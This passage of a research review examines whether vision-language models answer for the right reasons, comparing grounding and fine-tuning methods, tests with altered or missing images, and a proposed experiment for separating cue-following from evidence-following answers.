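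VisFIS also did not make the model's explanations agree better with the annotations on average. The rank correlation between them was 0.29 with normal training, 0.37 with alignment alone and 0.23 with VisFIS. Ying and colleagues suggest that an explanation's plausibility matters only if the explanation is faithful. On Reich and colleagues' FPVG test, the share of well-grounded answers on GQA rose from 25.4 to 32.6 per cent with VisFIS. But part of that rise may come from practice with the format, because FPVG checks the model's answers with some objects removed, and VisFIS trains the model on inputs like these.

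VisFIS made UpDn more accurate on shifted questions, but in most settings it hardly reduced the drop in accuracy between familiar and shifted questions. On GQA-101k, the drop was 20.0 points for normal UpDn and 19.9 for UpDn with VisFIS. It shrank from 8.8 to 7.5 points on VQA-HAT and from 13.2 to 12.6 for LXMERT. The only large reduction was for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, from 34.6 to 29.0 points. Reich and colleagues' results for GQA-101k also show a large gap after this training, even among well-grounded answers.

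On GQA-101k, VisFIS seems to improve the model generally, by about three points on both kinds of question. This is useful to anyone who needs the most accurate model, but it is weak evidence that wrong reasons caused the original drop.

### Giving the model evidence worth using

All these methods assume that the image features contain the relevant information. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) mainly challenges this assumption. Object detectors make many mistakes, so a training example may mark a banana as the relevant evidence when the detector has described it as a lemon. Reich and Schultz found that grounding methods can work much better when the features do contain the relevant information.

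Reich and Schultz tested their remedy, Infusion, which makes small changes to the image features during training so that the relevant objects always have accurate descriptions. The questions and answer frequencies stay the same. They ran the test on GQA-AUG, which edits the description of an object so that the correct answer changes, for example from "cat" to "dog".

| Model | Original questions, normal → Infusion | Edited questions, normal → Infusion | Edited: correct and well grounded |
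|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1 → 41.7 | 16.3 → 64.4 | 12.6 → 61.4 |
| LXMERT | 42.0 → 42.2 | 13.8 → 58.7 | 9.0 → 54.4 |
| MMN | 43.1 → 43.8 | 21.1 → 59.9 | 16.9 → 55.6 |
| MAC | 40.4 → 40.8 | 15.8 → 63.9 | 9.8 → 61.1 |

These are by far the largest gains of any method here, and nearly all the additional correct answers were well grounded. The share of edited questions that UpDn answered wrongly despite good grounding fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent. Reich and Schultz take this as a sign of better reasoning, because the model more often used the right evidence to reach the right answer.

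Part of the gain probably comes from the similarity between the infused training data and the edited test. Infusion makes the descriptions of the relevant objects agree with the correct answer in training, and GQA-AUG does the same in the test. A model trained with Infusion learns to always rely on the name of the relevant object, and is then tested on data where that name is reliable by design.

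Suppose a detector names animals correctly in 60 per cent of training images, while the rest of the scene suggests the right animal in 70 per cent. A model that can use only one of them should use the scene. If Infusion corrects every name, the model should use the names instead, and it will do very well on a test with perfect names and misleading scenes. On new photographs with the ordinary detector, it would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

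The real models, by contrast, kept the same accuracy or gained at most 1.6 points on the original questions, where the detector's errors remain. They gained 39 to 48 points on the edited questions, so the benefit depends heavily on having good features.

But similarity can't be the whole explanation. The edited questions put a dog where the surroundings and the usual answers still suggest a cat, and Infusion doesn't train the model on such reversals. The normally trained models also received the correct name in their input for the edited questions and mostly failed to use it. Infusion evidently changed what the models relied on. We would need a test with an ordinary detector and different common answers to find out how much this helps when photographs change, and not just the descriptions of objects.

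The main experiments compare Infusion only with normal training. A useful control would instead make the descriptions of an equal number of irrelevant objects more accurate. If this produced a similar gain, cleaner input alone could explain Infusion's gain.

### Keeping a text shortcut out of a video model

Current models are already trained when a developer adapts them to a task. This further training, called fine-tuning, can add a shortcut that the original model didn't have. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2026) studies this problem in models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos.

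They removed every question that the original model could answer three times in a row without the video. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, on the remaining 57,000 questions about which action a clip shows. Its accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 49.1 to 89.6 per cent with the video, and from 19.3 to 49.8 per cent without it. The model had learned regularities in the wording of the options that the filter had missed.

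Their method, VETO, doesn't require anyone to identify those regularities. It runs the original model on a few hundred questions without the video, records the numbers that each layer receives, and finds the directions that account for 95 per cent of their squared size. After every step of fine-tuning, it removes the part of the change that would affect the model's response to those directions. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, and only the first is ever active when there is no video. If a fine-tuning step would add 3 times the first number and 2 times the second to the layer's output, VETO changes the 3 to 0 and keeps the 2, so the model can still learn new responses to the second number.

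With VETO, accuracy on familiar questions was 89.2 per cent, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy without the video rose by only 6.0 points, compared with 30.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues then tested the models on six other sets of video questions, filtered in the same way.

| Unfamiliar test | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | VETO | Gain without video, ordinary | Gain without video, VETO |
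|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | 61.1 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 17.0 | 4.9 |
| Vinoground | 55.9 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 13.5 | 7.7 |
| AoTBench | 41.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| MVBench | 58.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| TVBench | 42.4 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| TempCompass | 64.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

VETO did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all six tests, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Its lead tended to be larger where it had done more to stop the model from learning to answer from the text alone, though six tests are too few to be confident in that pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning still improved accuracy on AoTBench by almost 12 points, even though the model also became better at answering without the video.

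The gains without video probably overstate how much of a shortcut the models learned. The filter removed questions that the original model could answer without the video, which pushed its accuracy without video below chance. Almost any change to the model would move that accuracy towards chance, and some of VETO's small gains may be due only to this.

Shin and colleagues ran a control similar to the random regions used to test HINT. When they blocked the same number of randomly chosen directions, accuracy without the video still rose by 30.4 points, so the choice of directions clearly matters for suppressing the shortcut. But the main results include this control only for familiar questions, and don't show whether random directions would also have improved accuracy on the six unfamiliar tests. That kind of improvement, from random regions, undermined the case for HINT.

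The evidence that VETO's model answered for the right reasons is also incomplete. Without the video, it was much less confident in its answers than the ordinary model, and it became confident when given the video. This suggests that it used the video, but it could have used the wrong part, such as the background instead of the moving hand.

### Separating what is in the picture from what follows

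A model can also identify the right objects and draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested for this with tasks whose rules stay fixed while the pictures change. In MNLogic, the model has to say whether a row of handwritten zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. In MNAdd, it has to add two handwritten numbers, and in KandLogic, it has to say whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The prompt always states the rule.

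They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter VLM on pictures from the easiest version of each task, labelled "3" in the table, and tested it on versions with more digits or objects. They compared it with VLC, in which the VLM only names the objects and a small logical program applies the rule. They also tried VLC with a VLM fine-tuned to name the objects in the easiest pictures.

| Method | MNLogic, 3 → 5 → 7 | MNAdd, 3 → 5 → 7 | KandLogic, 3 → 5 → 7 |
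|---|---|---|---|
| VLM without fine-tuning | 71.7 → 49.5 → 50.1 | 27.0 → 7.0 → 1.9 | 65.1 → 62.1 → 66.6 |
| VLM fine-tuned on answers | 99.8 → 46.6 → 52.0 | 79.7 → 2.5 → 1.4 | 100.0 → 64.3 → 57.8 |
| VLC | 97.4 → 72.8 → 60.3 | 54.6 → 57.8 → 52.1 | 96.0 → 90.0 → 92.2 |
| VLC, fine-tuned on naming | 99.8 → 90.5 → 83.8 | 86.5 → 68.3 → 53.1 | 100.0 → 99.2 → 97.4 |

The VLM fine-tuned on answers got almost every MNLogic question with three digits right but did no better than chance with five. Training the same VLM to name the digits, and having a program apply the rule, preserved most of the accuracy with five digits.

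Separating the two steps was not enough by itself. Prism, an existing system, uses the same VLM to name the objects but has a language model apply the rule. It named objects about as well as VLC on MNAdd but answered fewer questions correctly, and it scored about 50 per cent on MNLogic regardless of the number of digits. Prism is a good control for reasoning because it has nearly the same evidence as VLC and differs mainly in how it uses that evidence.

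Even VLC sometimes applies a sound rule to wrong evidence and gets the right answer by luck. On KandLogic with seven objects, before fine-tuning on naming, it answered 92.2 per cent of questions correctly, but the VLM's naming was right only 62.4 per cent of the time. A misread colour often doesn't affect whether the rule holds. In MNLogic, two misread digits cancel out because the number of ones stays odd or even as before.

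VLC is robust because Chen and colleagues wrote the correct rule into it. Its robustness shows the value of having the right rule, but not that a VLM can learn one. They limit their conclusions to tasks with explicit rules, which leaves out questions like whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, where the person asking can't supply a logical formula.

### Rewarding a model for pointing

A developer might instead reward a VLM for pointing to its evidence, for example by drawing a box around the banana before it answers "green". But in HINT's experiment with attention, training made UpDn attend to the right objects without making it more accurate on VQA-CP. A VLM could likewise learn to draw good boxes while still taking the answer from the question's wording.

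Scoring the boxes isn't enough to check for this. The developer could also recolour the boxed banana to see whether the answer changes to match, then measure accuracy on data in which the usual answers no longer hold. As a control, the developer could repeat the training with rewards for random boxes. Random boxes might themselves do harm, as with VisFIS, especially if the system enlarges the boxed area before answering. A third version, trained for just as long but rewarded only for correct answers, would show whether rewarding good boxes helps or rewarding random ones merely hurts.

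## Do current vision-language models lose accuracy when a familiar cue is removed?

Current VLMs often lose most of their accuracy when a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In 2025, five leading models could all count the legs of an ordinary animal but almost never detected an extra leg in a picture. The loss varies widely between tasks, and removing the misleading cue can restore some of the accuracy.

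Some researchers withhold the image, so a model has only the cues in the text. This shows how well it can answer from those cues alone, but not how well it answers when they are misleading or missing. Others alter an object so that the usual answer becomes wrong, or remove the cue but keep the evidence for the correct answer.

### Scores without the image

Leading models of 2025 kept most of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. For three models and three benchmarks, the researchers also published how many questions each model answered correctly without the images. The table shows these counts as percentages before the arrow and the scores with images after it.

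| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8 → 61.5 | 44.9 → 63.5 | 32.1 → 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9 → 65.5 | 49.2 → 65.9 | 37.9 → 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9 → 76.0 | 49.6 → 68.0 | 44.6 → 81.0 |

Every score without the image is well above chance. Asadi and colleagues also write that, in every case they tested, a model's score without the image was higher than the gain from adding the image. Gemini 3 Pro's scores don't fit this claim on the first two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1 per cent without the image, and adding the image raised its score by 36.7 points. On all three benchmarks, it had the highest score with the image and the lowest without it. Perhaps it relies less on the text, or it more often declined to answer when the image was missing.

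*Chimera* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open VLMs on diagrams from Wikipedia, with four options per question, so chance is 25 per cent. The models averaged 80.6 per cent on the simplest questions, which ask them to identify something in the diagram. With a blank image they still did better than chance, and some came close to their normal accuracy. Chi and colleagues estimated the overall size of this shortcut, answering without the diagram, at about 15 per cent.

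They had tried to exclude questions that could be answered without the diagram. They had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, attempt the questions without the diagrams, and discarded any diagram whose identification question it could answer. Four experts then checked 300 of the remaining diagrams and judged that between 79 and 100 per cent of them had only questions that required the diagram. Some questions evidently still contained hints. One question asked which colour stood for the television channel ITV4 in a graph. Without the graph, a 90-billion-parameter Llama model reasoned that the colour was probably distinct from those of the other channels, and correctly chose teal. That answer could have been luck, since there were only four options.

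### Why a guessable question proves little

A high score without the image shows that a model can use a shortcut, but not whether it does so when it has the image. Suppose a model answers 44 of 100 questions correctly without the image and 62 with it. It might use the image for only 18 of those 62, or for all 62, including 44 that it could have answered without it.

A dataset can contain a shortcut that models don't use, as a test of sarcasm shows. In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) paired each photograph with a sarcastic caption and with one that simply didn't match. A text classifier trained on the captions alone labelled both correctly for 99.3 per cent of the photographs, so the captions contained an almost perfect shortcut. Three of the four VLMs, which the researchers hadn't trained for the task, did not use it. They labelled both captions correctly for only 7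 to 13 per cent of the photographs, when guessing would give 25 per cent.

Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, about three quarters of each benchmark, and tested models with the image on the rest. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent on MicroVQA and from 65.5 to 41.1 per cent on MedXpertQA-MM, but only from 76.0 to 67.1 per cent on MMMU-Pro. On MicroVQA it answered 37 of the remaining 240 questions correctly, fewer than the 48 expected from random guessing. The text may still have led it to choose wrong options even though it had the image.

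But the filter probably also removes many questions that the models answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49 per cent of the questions. Hard questions, and questions with a wrong official answer, are also more likely to remain. The lower scores are consistent with the models relying on text cues, but harder questions could also explain part of the drop.

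### Familiar objects with one detail changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They altered familiar objects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird, and asked the same neutral questions as before, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models scored 100 per cent on 66 unaltered images. On the altered images in the main test, their accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent, and about three quarters of their answers matched what the familiar version or surrounding pattern suggested.

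The table gives the average for these five models and the score of GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later.

| Task | What they changed | Five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added a leg | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Logos | Altered a feature, such as the number of stripes | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Flags | Added or removed a star or stripe | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess pieces | Removed or replaced one piece | 26.3% | 84.7% |
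| Game boards | Added or removed a row or column | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions | Reversed the correct answer in half the images | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Patterned grids | Made one cell break the pattern | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Average | | 17.1% | 30.7% |

The 100 and 17 per cent scores are not strictly comparable. The check on unaltered images left out the grids, which have no familiar version, and for the illusions it asked only whether the models knew the illusion's name and the usual question and answer. When the five models had to judge the illusions themselves, they scored 78.0 per cent on the originals and 23.7 per cent on the reversed versions, where guessing would give 50. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the reversed versions (65.9 per cent) than on the originals (42.7 per cent).

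People can do the counting tasks by eye. Under a time limit, they scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, and they could count the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

A model might miss the extra leg because it relies on the usual number, or because it can't count such details. Vo and colleagues found signs of both. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95.3 per cent of the time, but the complete model answered "four" for 99.4 per cent of the five-legged ones. The leg count seems to have been available inside the model, although the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of the image editing instead.

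An experiment with hints suggests that some models also count badly. The researchers showed models a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5 to 60.8 per cent. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number of legs fell from 97.3 to 13.0 per cent, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8.3 per cent, because most of its other answers were also wrong.

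### Taking the misleading cue away

The background of these pictures is also a cue, because it helps a model recognise the familiar object. When Vo and colleagues removed or greatly changed the background and asked the same questions, the five models' average accuracy rose from 17.05 to 38.1 per cent, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7 to 35.1 per cent. Removing a cue can therefore make a model more accurate when the cue was misleading.

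Correct answers rose by only about half of that 41-point fall in usual answers. The gain may also exaggerate the background's importance, because a picture with less in it is easier to examine. When the researchers instead strengthened the cue by writing the familiar subject's name above the picture, accuracy fell to 12.6 per cent, and o3 and o4-mini each lost more than six points.

Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the picture raised accuracy by just 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7. Repeating the questions hardly helped either. Over five runs, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave their most common answer an average of 93 per cent of the time.

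Mukhametsharip and colleagues removed and added cues of another kind, such as hashtags and words like "ironic", without changing whether the caption was sarcastic. The four open VLMs they tested often changed their answers, and text inside the image had the largest effect. The test provides little evidence about the cue words themselves, because only 19 of the 1,000 sarcastic captions contained an obvious one to remove.

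### Different images and larger models

*Vision Language Models are Biased* mostly tests counting, which models do especially badly at. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares original and altered images in five areas, and its results are more varied.

| Area | GPT-5, original → altered | Claude Sonnet 4, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 97.1 → 57.7 | 88.8 → 62.3 |
| Counting | 93.2 → 15.1 | 84.1 → 19.5 |
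| Fashion | 67.8 → 44.3 | 55.5 → 42.6 |
| Industry | 72.6 → 85.1 | 77.7 → 67.3 |
| Medical | 60.8 → 31.5 | 47.6 → 41.5 |
| Average | 78.3 → 46.7 | 70.7 → 46.6 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell 78 points on counting but rose 12.5 points on industrial images. Perhaps GPT-5 was already inclined to give some answers that the edits to the industrial images made correct. On average, its accuracy fell more than Claude Sonnet 4's (about 32 points against about 24), mainly because it had done better on the original images. The two models were equally accurate on the altered images.

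Larger size helped with some cues but not others. On the altered existence questions, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 74.4 per cent and the 8-billion version 31.9 per cent. On counting, the larger version scored 13.0 per cent and the smaller 14.8 per cent. Chi and colleagues found that larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones with a blank image, which suggests that the larger models relied less on hints in the wording. The 72-billion version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 3-billion version without the diagram, but with it the larger version scored 94.3 per cent and the smaller 88.2 per cent.

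However, larger models gave the usual answer more often when familiar objects were altered. Vo and colleagues found that the share of usual answers rose from 53 to 68 per cent between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 59 to 72 per cent between the smaller and larger versions of Pixtral. They suspect that larger models have memorised more. These results cover only two pairs of models, but like the 40-model study by Mohammad and Younis, they indicate that low reliance on one cue does not guarantee low reliance on another.

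Training for the task mattered more than size. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters but was trained to count, got 74.4 per cent of the altered animals right and averaged 33.3 per cent over all seven tasks. But it got none of the patterned grids right, so it had not learned to count everything.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may do better. Alzahrani and colleagues included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 in their test of altered counts, but they normally switched reasoning off and limited answers to 128 tokens, so these models had little chance to check their initial answers.

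### Does longer reasoning help?

Vo and colleagues compared accuracy with the amount of reasoning in o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 on pictures with changes such as an extra leg. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of about 40 per cent, then fell. The models gave the usual answer less often as they reasoned for longer, even where accuracy fell. The fall doesn't prove that too much reasoning does harm, since models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest.

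o3 did no reasoning at all 36 per cent of the time. Tools for cropping and enlarging pictures raised o4-mini's accuracy from 23.2 to only 25.1 per cent, partly because it used them on just 30 per cent of the questions. When it did use them, spending more time went with higher accuracy throughout.

Chess pieces were a partial exception. The three reasoning models among the original five scored between 27 and 44 per cent, and the other two scored 9 per cent. GPT-5 scored 84.7 per cent, the clearest case of a newer reasoning model overcoming much of the problem.

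Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added a cue instead of altering the evidence. They took questions from two mathematics benchmarks and one general benchmark, and used an image model to insert something true but irrelevant into each picture. The original evidence stayed visible and the correct answer did not change. People checked all 800 pictures and kept 506.

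The researchers compared two ordinary VLMs with six versions that had received extra training in reasoning, five based on Qwen2.5-VL and one on Qwen3-VL. The table includes the Qwen2.5-VL versions with the smallest and largest losses in accuracy. The last two columns show how often right and wrong answers mentioned the distractor.

| Model | Accuracy, clean → distracted | Loss | Mentioned when right | Mentioned when wrong |
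|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 → 73.7 | 6.3 | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| MMR1 (reasoning) | 83.4 → 75.3 | 8.1 | 27.3% | 44.0% |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning) | 82.2 → 69.4 | 12.8 | 21.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 → 83.6 | 1.2 | 35.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 → 81.0 | 4.0 | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 → 69.2 | 7.5 | 13.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 → 78.1 | 3.6 | 9.1% | 53.4% |

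With distractors, all six reasoning versions kept less of their accuracy than the models they came from, by 5.0 points on average. When Sun and colleagues instead degraded the same 506 pictures with ordinary damage such as blur and noise, the reasoning versions kept 1.3 points more than the originals on average, so they were not simply more fragile in general. MMR1 was still more accurate than the original Qwen2.5-VL on the pictures with distractors, because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

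The study compares models with different training and does not vary how long a single model reasons. It therefore shows that reasoning training was associated with larger accuracy losses, but not that longer reasoning caused them. The difference between the two Qwen3-VL models is also small, about 14 questions.

A model that fails this test may still have based its original correct answer entirely on the right evidence, because the distractor was absent from the clean picture. The test measures how easily something new can distract a model from that evidence.

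Wrong answers mentioned the distractor much more often than right ones, and Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that it entered the reasoning. But written reasoning is weak evidence of what a model used, and many of these questions were difficult even without the distractor. About 11 per cent of all GPT-5's answers were wrong and mentioned the distractor, but its accuracy fell by only 3.6 percentage points. GPT-5 may well have got many of those questions wrong anyway and mentioned the distractor because the questions were hard for it.

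### Correct medical answers with invented findings

Asadi and colleagues found that models picked correct answers to medical questions without receiving the scans, and justified them with made-up visual findings. In a separate example, the researchers asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without supplying one. It described a heart of normal size and clear lungs, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. For a healthy patient, that conclusion would be correct and the report would look like a careful reading.

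The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when there was none, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of image. The model named diseases considerably more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common. A model that answers correctly from the text alone may therefore also report a serious illness when an image fails to upload.

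Asadi and colleagues did not test whether these correct answers held up on a different kind of medical data. Their text-only model beat radiologists on held-out questions, but those questions came from the same collection as its training questions, so the same hints in the wording could still help it. It would probably do badly on questions that doctors wrote for their own patients. Because the scans were missing, the results also don't show how often a model invents findings when it does receive the scan.

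*Seeing What Is Actually There* reports that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 60.8 to 31.5 per cent on altered medical images, and that 66.3 per cent of its answers to those images were errors that matched the usual expectation. These results measure robustness to edits, but they don't show which of the correct answers to the original images were based on reading the image properly.

### Which studies measured both reasons and robustness?

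Many studies of current models measure only one side of the question, and those that measure both use rather indirect evidence about reasons.

| Study | Evidence about reasons | Test on changed images or cues |
|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | Answers and explanations without the image | None |
| Chi and colleagues | Answers with a blank image | None with altered facts |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | Only whether errors match the usual answer | Altered images |
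| Vo and colleagues | Usual answers, effect of the background, internal activity of one small model | Altered objects |
| Sun and colleagues | Mentions of the distractor | Added distractors |
| Mukhametsharip and colleagues | Effect of removing or adding a chosen cue | The same edits |

Vo and colleagues come closest to measuring both, because they changed the suspected cue as well as the object, but they did this on pictures that were already altered. All five models scored 100 per cent on the unaltered pictures, and the test did not show which of those correct answers came from counting and which came from memory.

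## What experiment would settle whether wrong reasons cause the failures?

An experiment could settle whether wrong reasons cause the failures by sorting a model's correct answers by their reasons before any distribution shift, then testing the same questions under several kinds of shift. With only one kind, failures caused by wrong reasons are hard to tell apart from failures caused by hard questions or a weak model.

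Suppose bananas are yellow in kitchens and green on trees, and both colours are equally common, so a model can't infer the colour from the question alone. The model receives a photograph of a yellow banana in a kitchen and correctly answers "yellow". The banana is the relevant evidence and the kitchen is the cue.

### Sorting the correct answers

The banana and the kitchen both support "yellow", so the correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. To find out, the experimenter recolours the banana (the evidence) green and leaves the kitchen (the cue) unchanged. The original answer counts as evidence-following if the model now answers "green", and as cue-following if it still answers "yellow". Any other answer goes into a third group, as in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, because a model that answers "brown" may just have trouble with the edited picture.

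This step uses the idea behind contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues built for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Experts make small changes to a test item, usually ones that change the correct answer, without consulting any model. A model is consistent on a set if it gets the original and every changed version right. On a dataset that asks whether a sentence about two photographs is true, LXMERT scored 76.4 per cent on the original test and 61.1 per cent on the changed items, and was consistent on only 30.1 per cent of the sets. In four text datasets, people did nearly as well on the changed items as on the originals, so those items were not much harder.

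Contrast sets show that a model fails on small variations of a question it was tested on, but they don't include changes that should be harmless whichever reason the model relies on. They also can't confirm that a model answers for a good reason, as Gardner and colleagues admit, because nobody can try every possible change.

The sorting edit has to be local. *Evidence-RL* (2026) points out that corrupting the whole image can show whether an answer depends on the image, but not whether it depends on the evidence that settles the question. The experimenter also needs to check whether the model is sensitive to editing in general, by recolouring the tablecloth with the same tool. If that changes the answer too, the question should go into the third group.

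Such edits are now fairly cheap to make. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) had an image model change one object or attribute so that a wrong option became clearly true and the original answer clearly false. The instructions ruled out tiny details and new camera angles. Of 5,079 attempts, 4,396 (86.6 per cent) succeeded. The work took about 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan.

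People still need to check the results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a peacock a third leg. They kept a picture only if two annotators who didn't know the intended answer both gave it. They also generated or regenerated the ordinary pictures with the same image model as the altered ones. Otherwise the models being tested might have done worse on the altered pictures just because they looked artificial.

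### Three ways to retest

The experimenter then makes three new versions of the original photograph. "Yellow" is still the correct answer in all of them. An original answer counts as surviving if the model gives it again.

| Change | Example | What the cue suggests | The evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the cue | Put the same banana on a tree | Green | The same yellow banana |
| Change the appearance | Make the photograph look like a cheap webcam's | Yellow | A yellow banana that is less clear |
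| Change neither | Remove a clock from the kitchen wall | Yellow | The same yellow banana |

For each version, the experimenter compares the share of cue-following answers that survive with the share of evidence-following ones.

The change in appearance must leave the banana's colour visible to people. Zhou and colleagues blurred pictures in seven steps, but only the milder steps would be suitable. Akula and colleagues separated new kinds of image from new kinds of question, but didn't ask the same questions about both kinds of image.

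The third change has a precedent. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) automatically removed small objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned and that hardly overlapped with anything relevant. All three annotators agreed that the original answer still held in 91 per cent of about 5,000 edits, which were chosen for checking after an analysis of the models' inconsistencies. In this experiment, the removed object must also be unrelated to the cue, which rules out the cooker because removing it would make the room look less like a kitchen.

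Even these edits turned 2.9 to 7.4 per cent of all answers from right to wrong, depending on the model, and almost as many (2.6 to 6.9 per cent) from wrong to right. Agarwal and colleagues argue that flips to the correct answer should be extremely rare by chance, since the models chose among 3,000 answers, and conclude that the models had used the removed objects. But a model that scores "yellow" and "green" almost equally could flip either way after almost any small change. If an experiment starts only with correct answers, some of these close calls will become wrong whatever it does to the picture, and the third change measures how many.

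### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Cue broken | Appearance changed | Neither changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons hurt only through the broken cue | Cue-following answers fail more | No such gap | No gap |
| Wrong reasons mark a generally weaker model | Cue-following answers fail more | Cue-following answers fail more | No gap |
| Wrong reasons mark hard questions | Cue-following answers fail more | Cue-following answers fail more | Cue-following answers fail more |

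Under the first explanation, a model that infers "yellow" from the kitchen should answer correctly until the background changes, for example from a kitchen to a tree. If the banana's appearance changes instead, this model could even outperform one that uses the banana, because blurring the banana affects only the model that relies on it.

The second explanation applies when answers are pooled from several models. Weaker models may give more cue-following answers and also cope worse with unfamiliar pictures, without the first causing the second. If so, removing a clock should do little harm, because the picture stays about as familiar as before. This prediction isn't certain, because the least accurate of Agarwal and colleagues' three models also lost the most correct answers when irrelevant objects were removed. Comparing answers within one model, or between models with equal accuracy on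 familiar questions, reduces this problem.

The third explanation is that the banana is small or badly lit, which makes the model rely on the kitchen as a cue and also makes its answer easy to change. If so, answers that rely on cues will fail more often no matter what changes.

The three changes also need to be about equally severe. Suppose answers to hard questions always fail twice as often as other answers. Under a severe change, 30 per cent of them might fail compared with 15 per cent of the others. Under a mild change, the figures might be 6 and 3 per cent, and a small experiment would probably miss the difference. If the severe change was the one that broke the cue, the experimenter would wrongly blame the broken cue for an effect of difficulty. To avoid this, the experimenter could run a pilot on other questions and strengthen the milder changes, for example by removing several irrelevant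 objects, until evidence-following answers stay correct about equally often under each change.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The edit used to sort the answers has to differ from the edit used to test them. If both edits recolour the banana, the cue-following answers will fail almost by definition. The design above therefore changes the banana in the first edit and its surroundings in the second.

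The sorting shouldn't depend on a single edit either. Mohammad and Younis measured how sentences pasted into pictures affected VLMs, then tested a sentence with new wording in a new position. For six models, the new sentence changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as they would have predicted from a single earlier version. Averaging over four versions gave better predictions. Here, that would mean recolouring the banana in several ways and keeping only the answers that fall into the same group each time.

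Each test also needs a matched control, which in this case is a second kitchen. Mohammad and Younis used "placebo" edits as a further check. On two models, these edits shifted the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the relevant object did.

The experimenter has to measure difficulty independently of the tested model. Other VLMs would be poorly suited to this, because the kitchen may help them too and make a question about a badly lit banana look easy. It would be better to measure how often people name the colour correctly after a brief look at the banana with its surroundings hidden. The experimenter can then compare answers that follow the cue with answers that follow the evidence on equally difficult questions.

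Wrong labels can also make correct answers look like failures. Mohammad and Younis had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 837 questions on which at least 27 of 30 models had been marked wrong. It judged 722 of the labels to be wrong. After they removed the flagged questions, the model chosen by their method had an error of 9.1 per cent on misleading OpenImages questions, down from 18.4 per cent.

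The experimenter should fix the groups, the edits and the predictions before any retest. Mohammad and Younis did this by recording a hash of each prediction file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The predictions should include how large a gap counts as meaningful, since almost any tiny difference becomes statistically significant with enough questions.

### How many answers and how many models?

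Suppose 70 per cent of evidence-following answers survive a change and 60 per cent of cue-following ones do. The number of answers needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates and p is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.70 and 0.60, this is (1.322 + 0.565)²/0.01, or about 356 answers per group.

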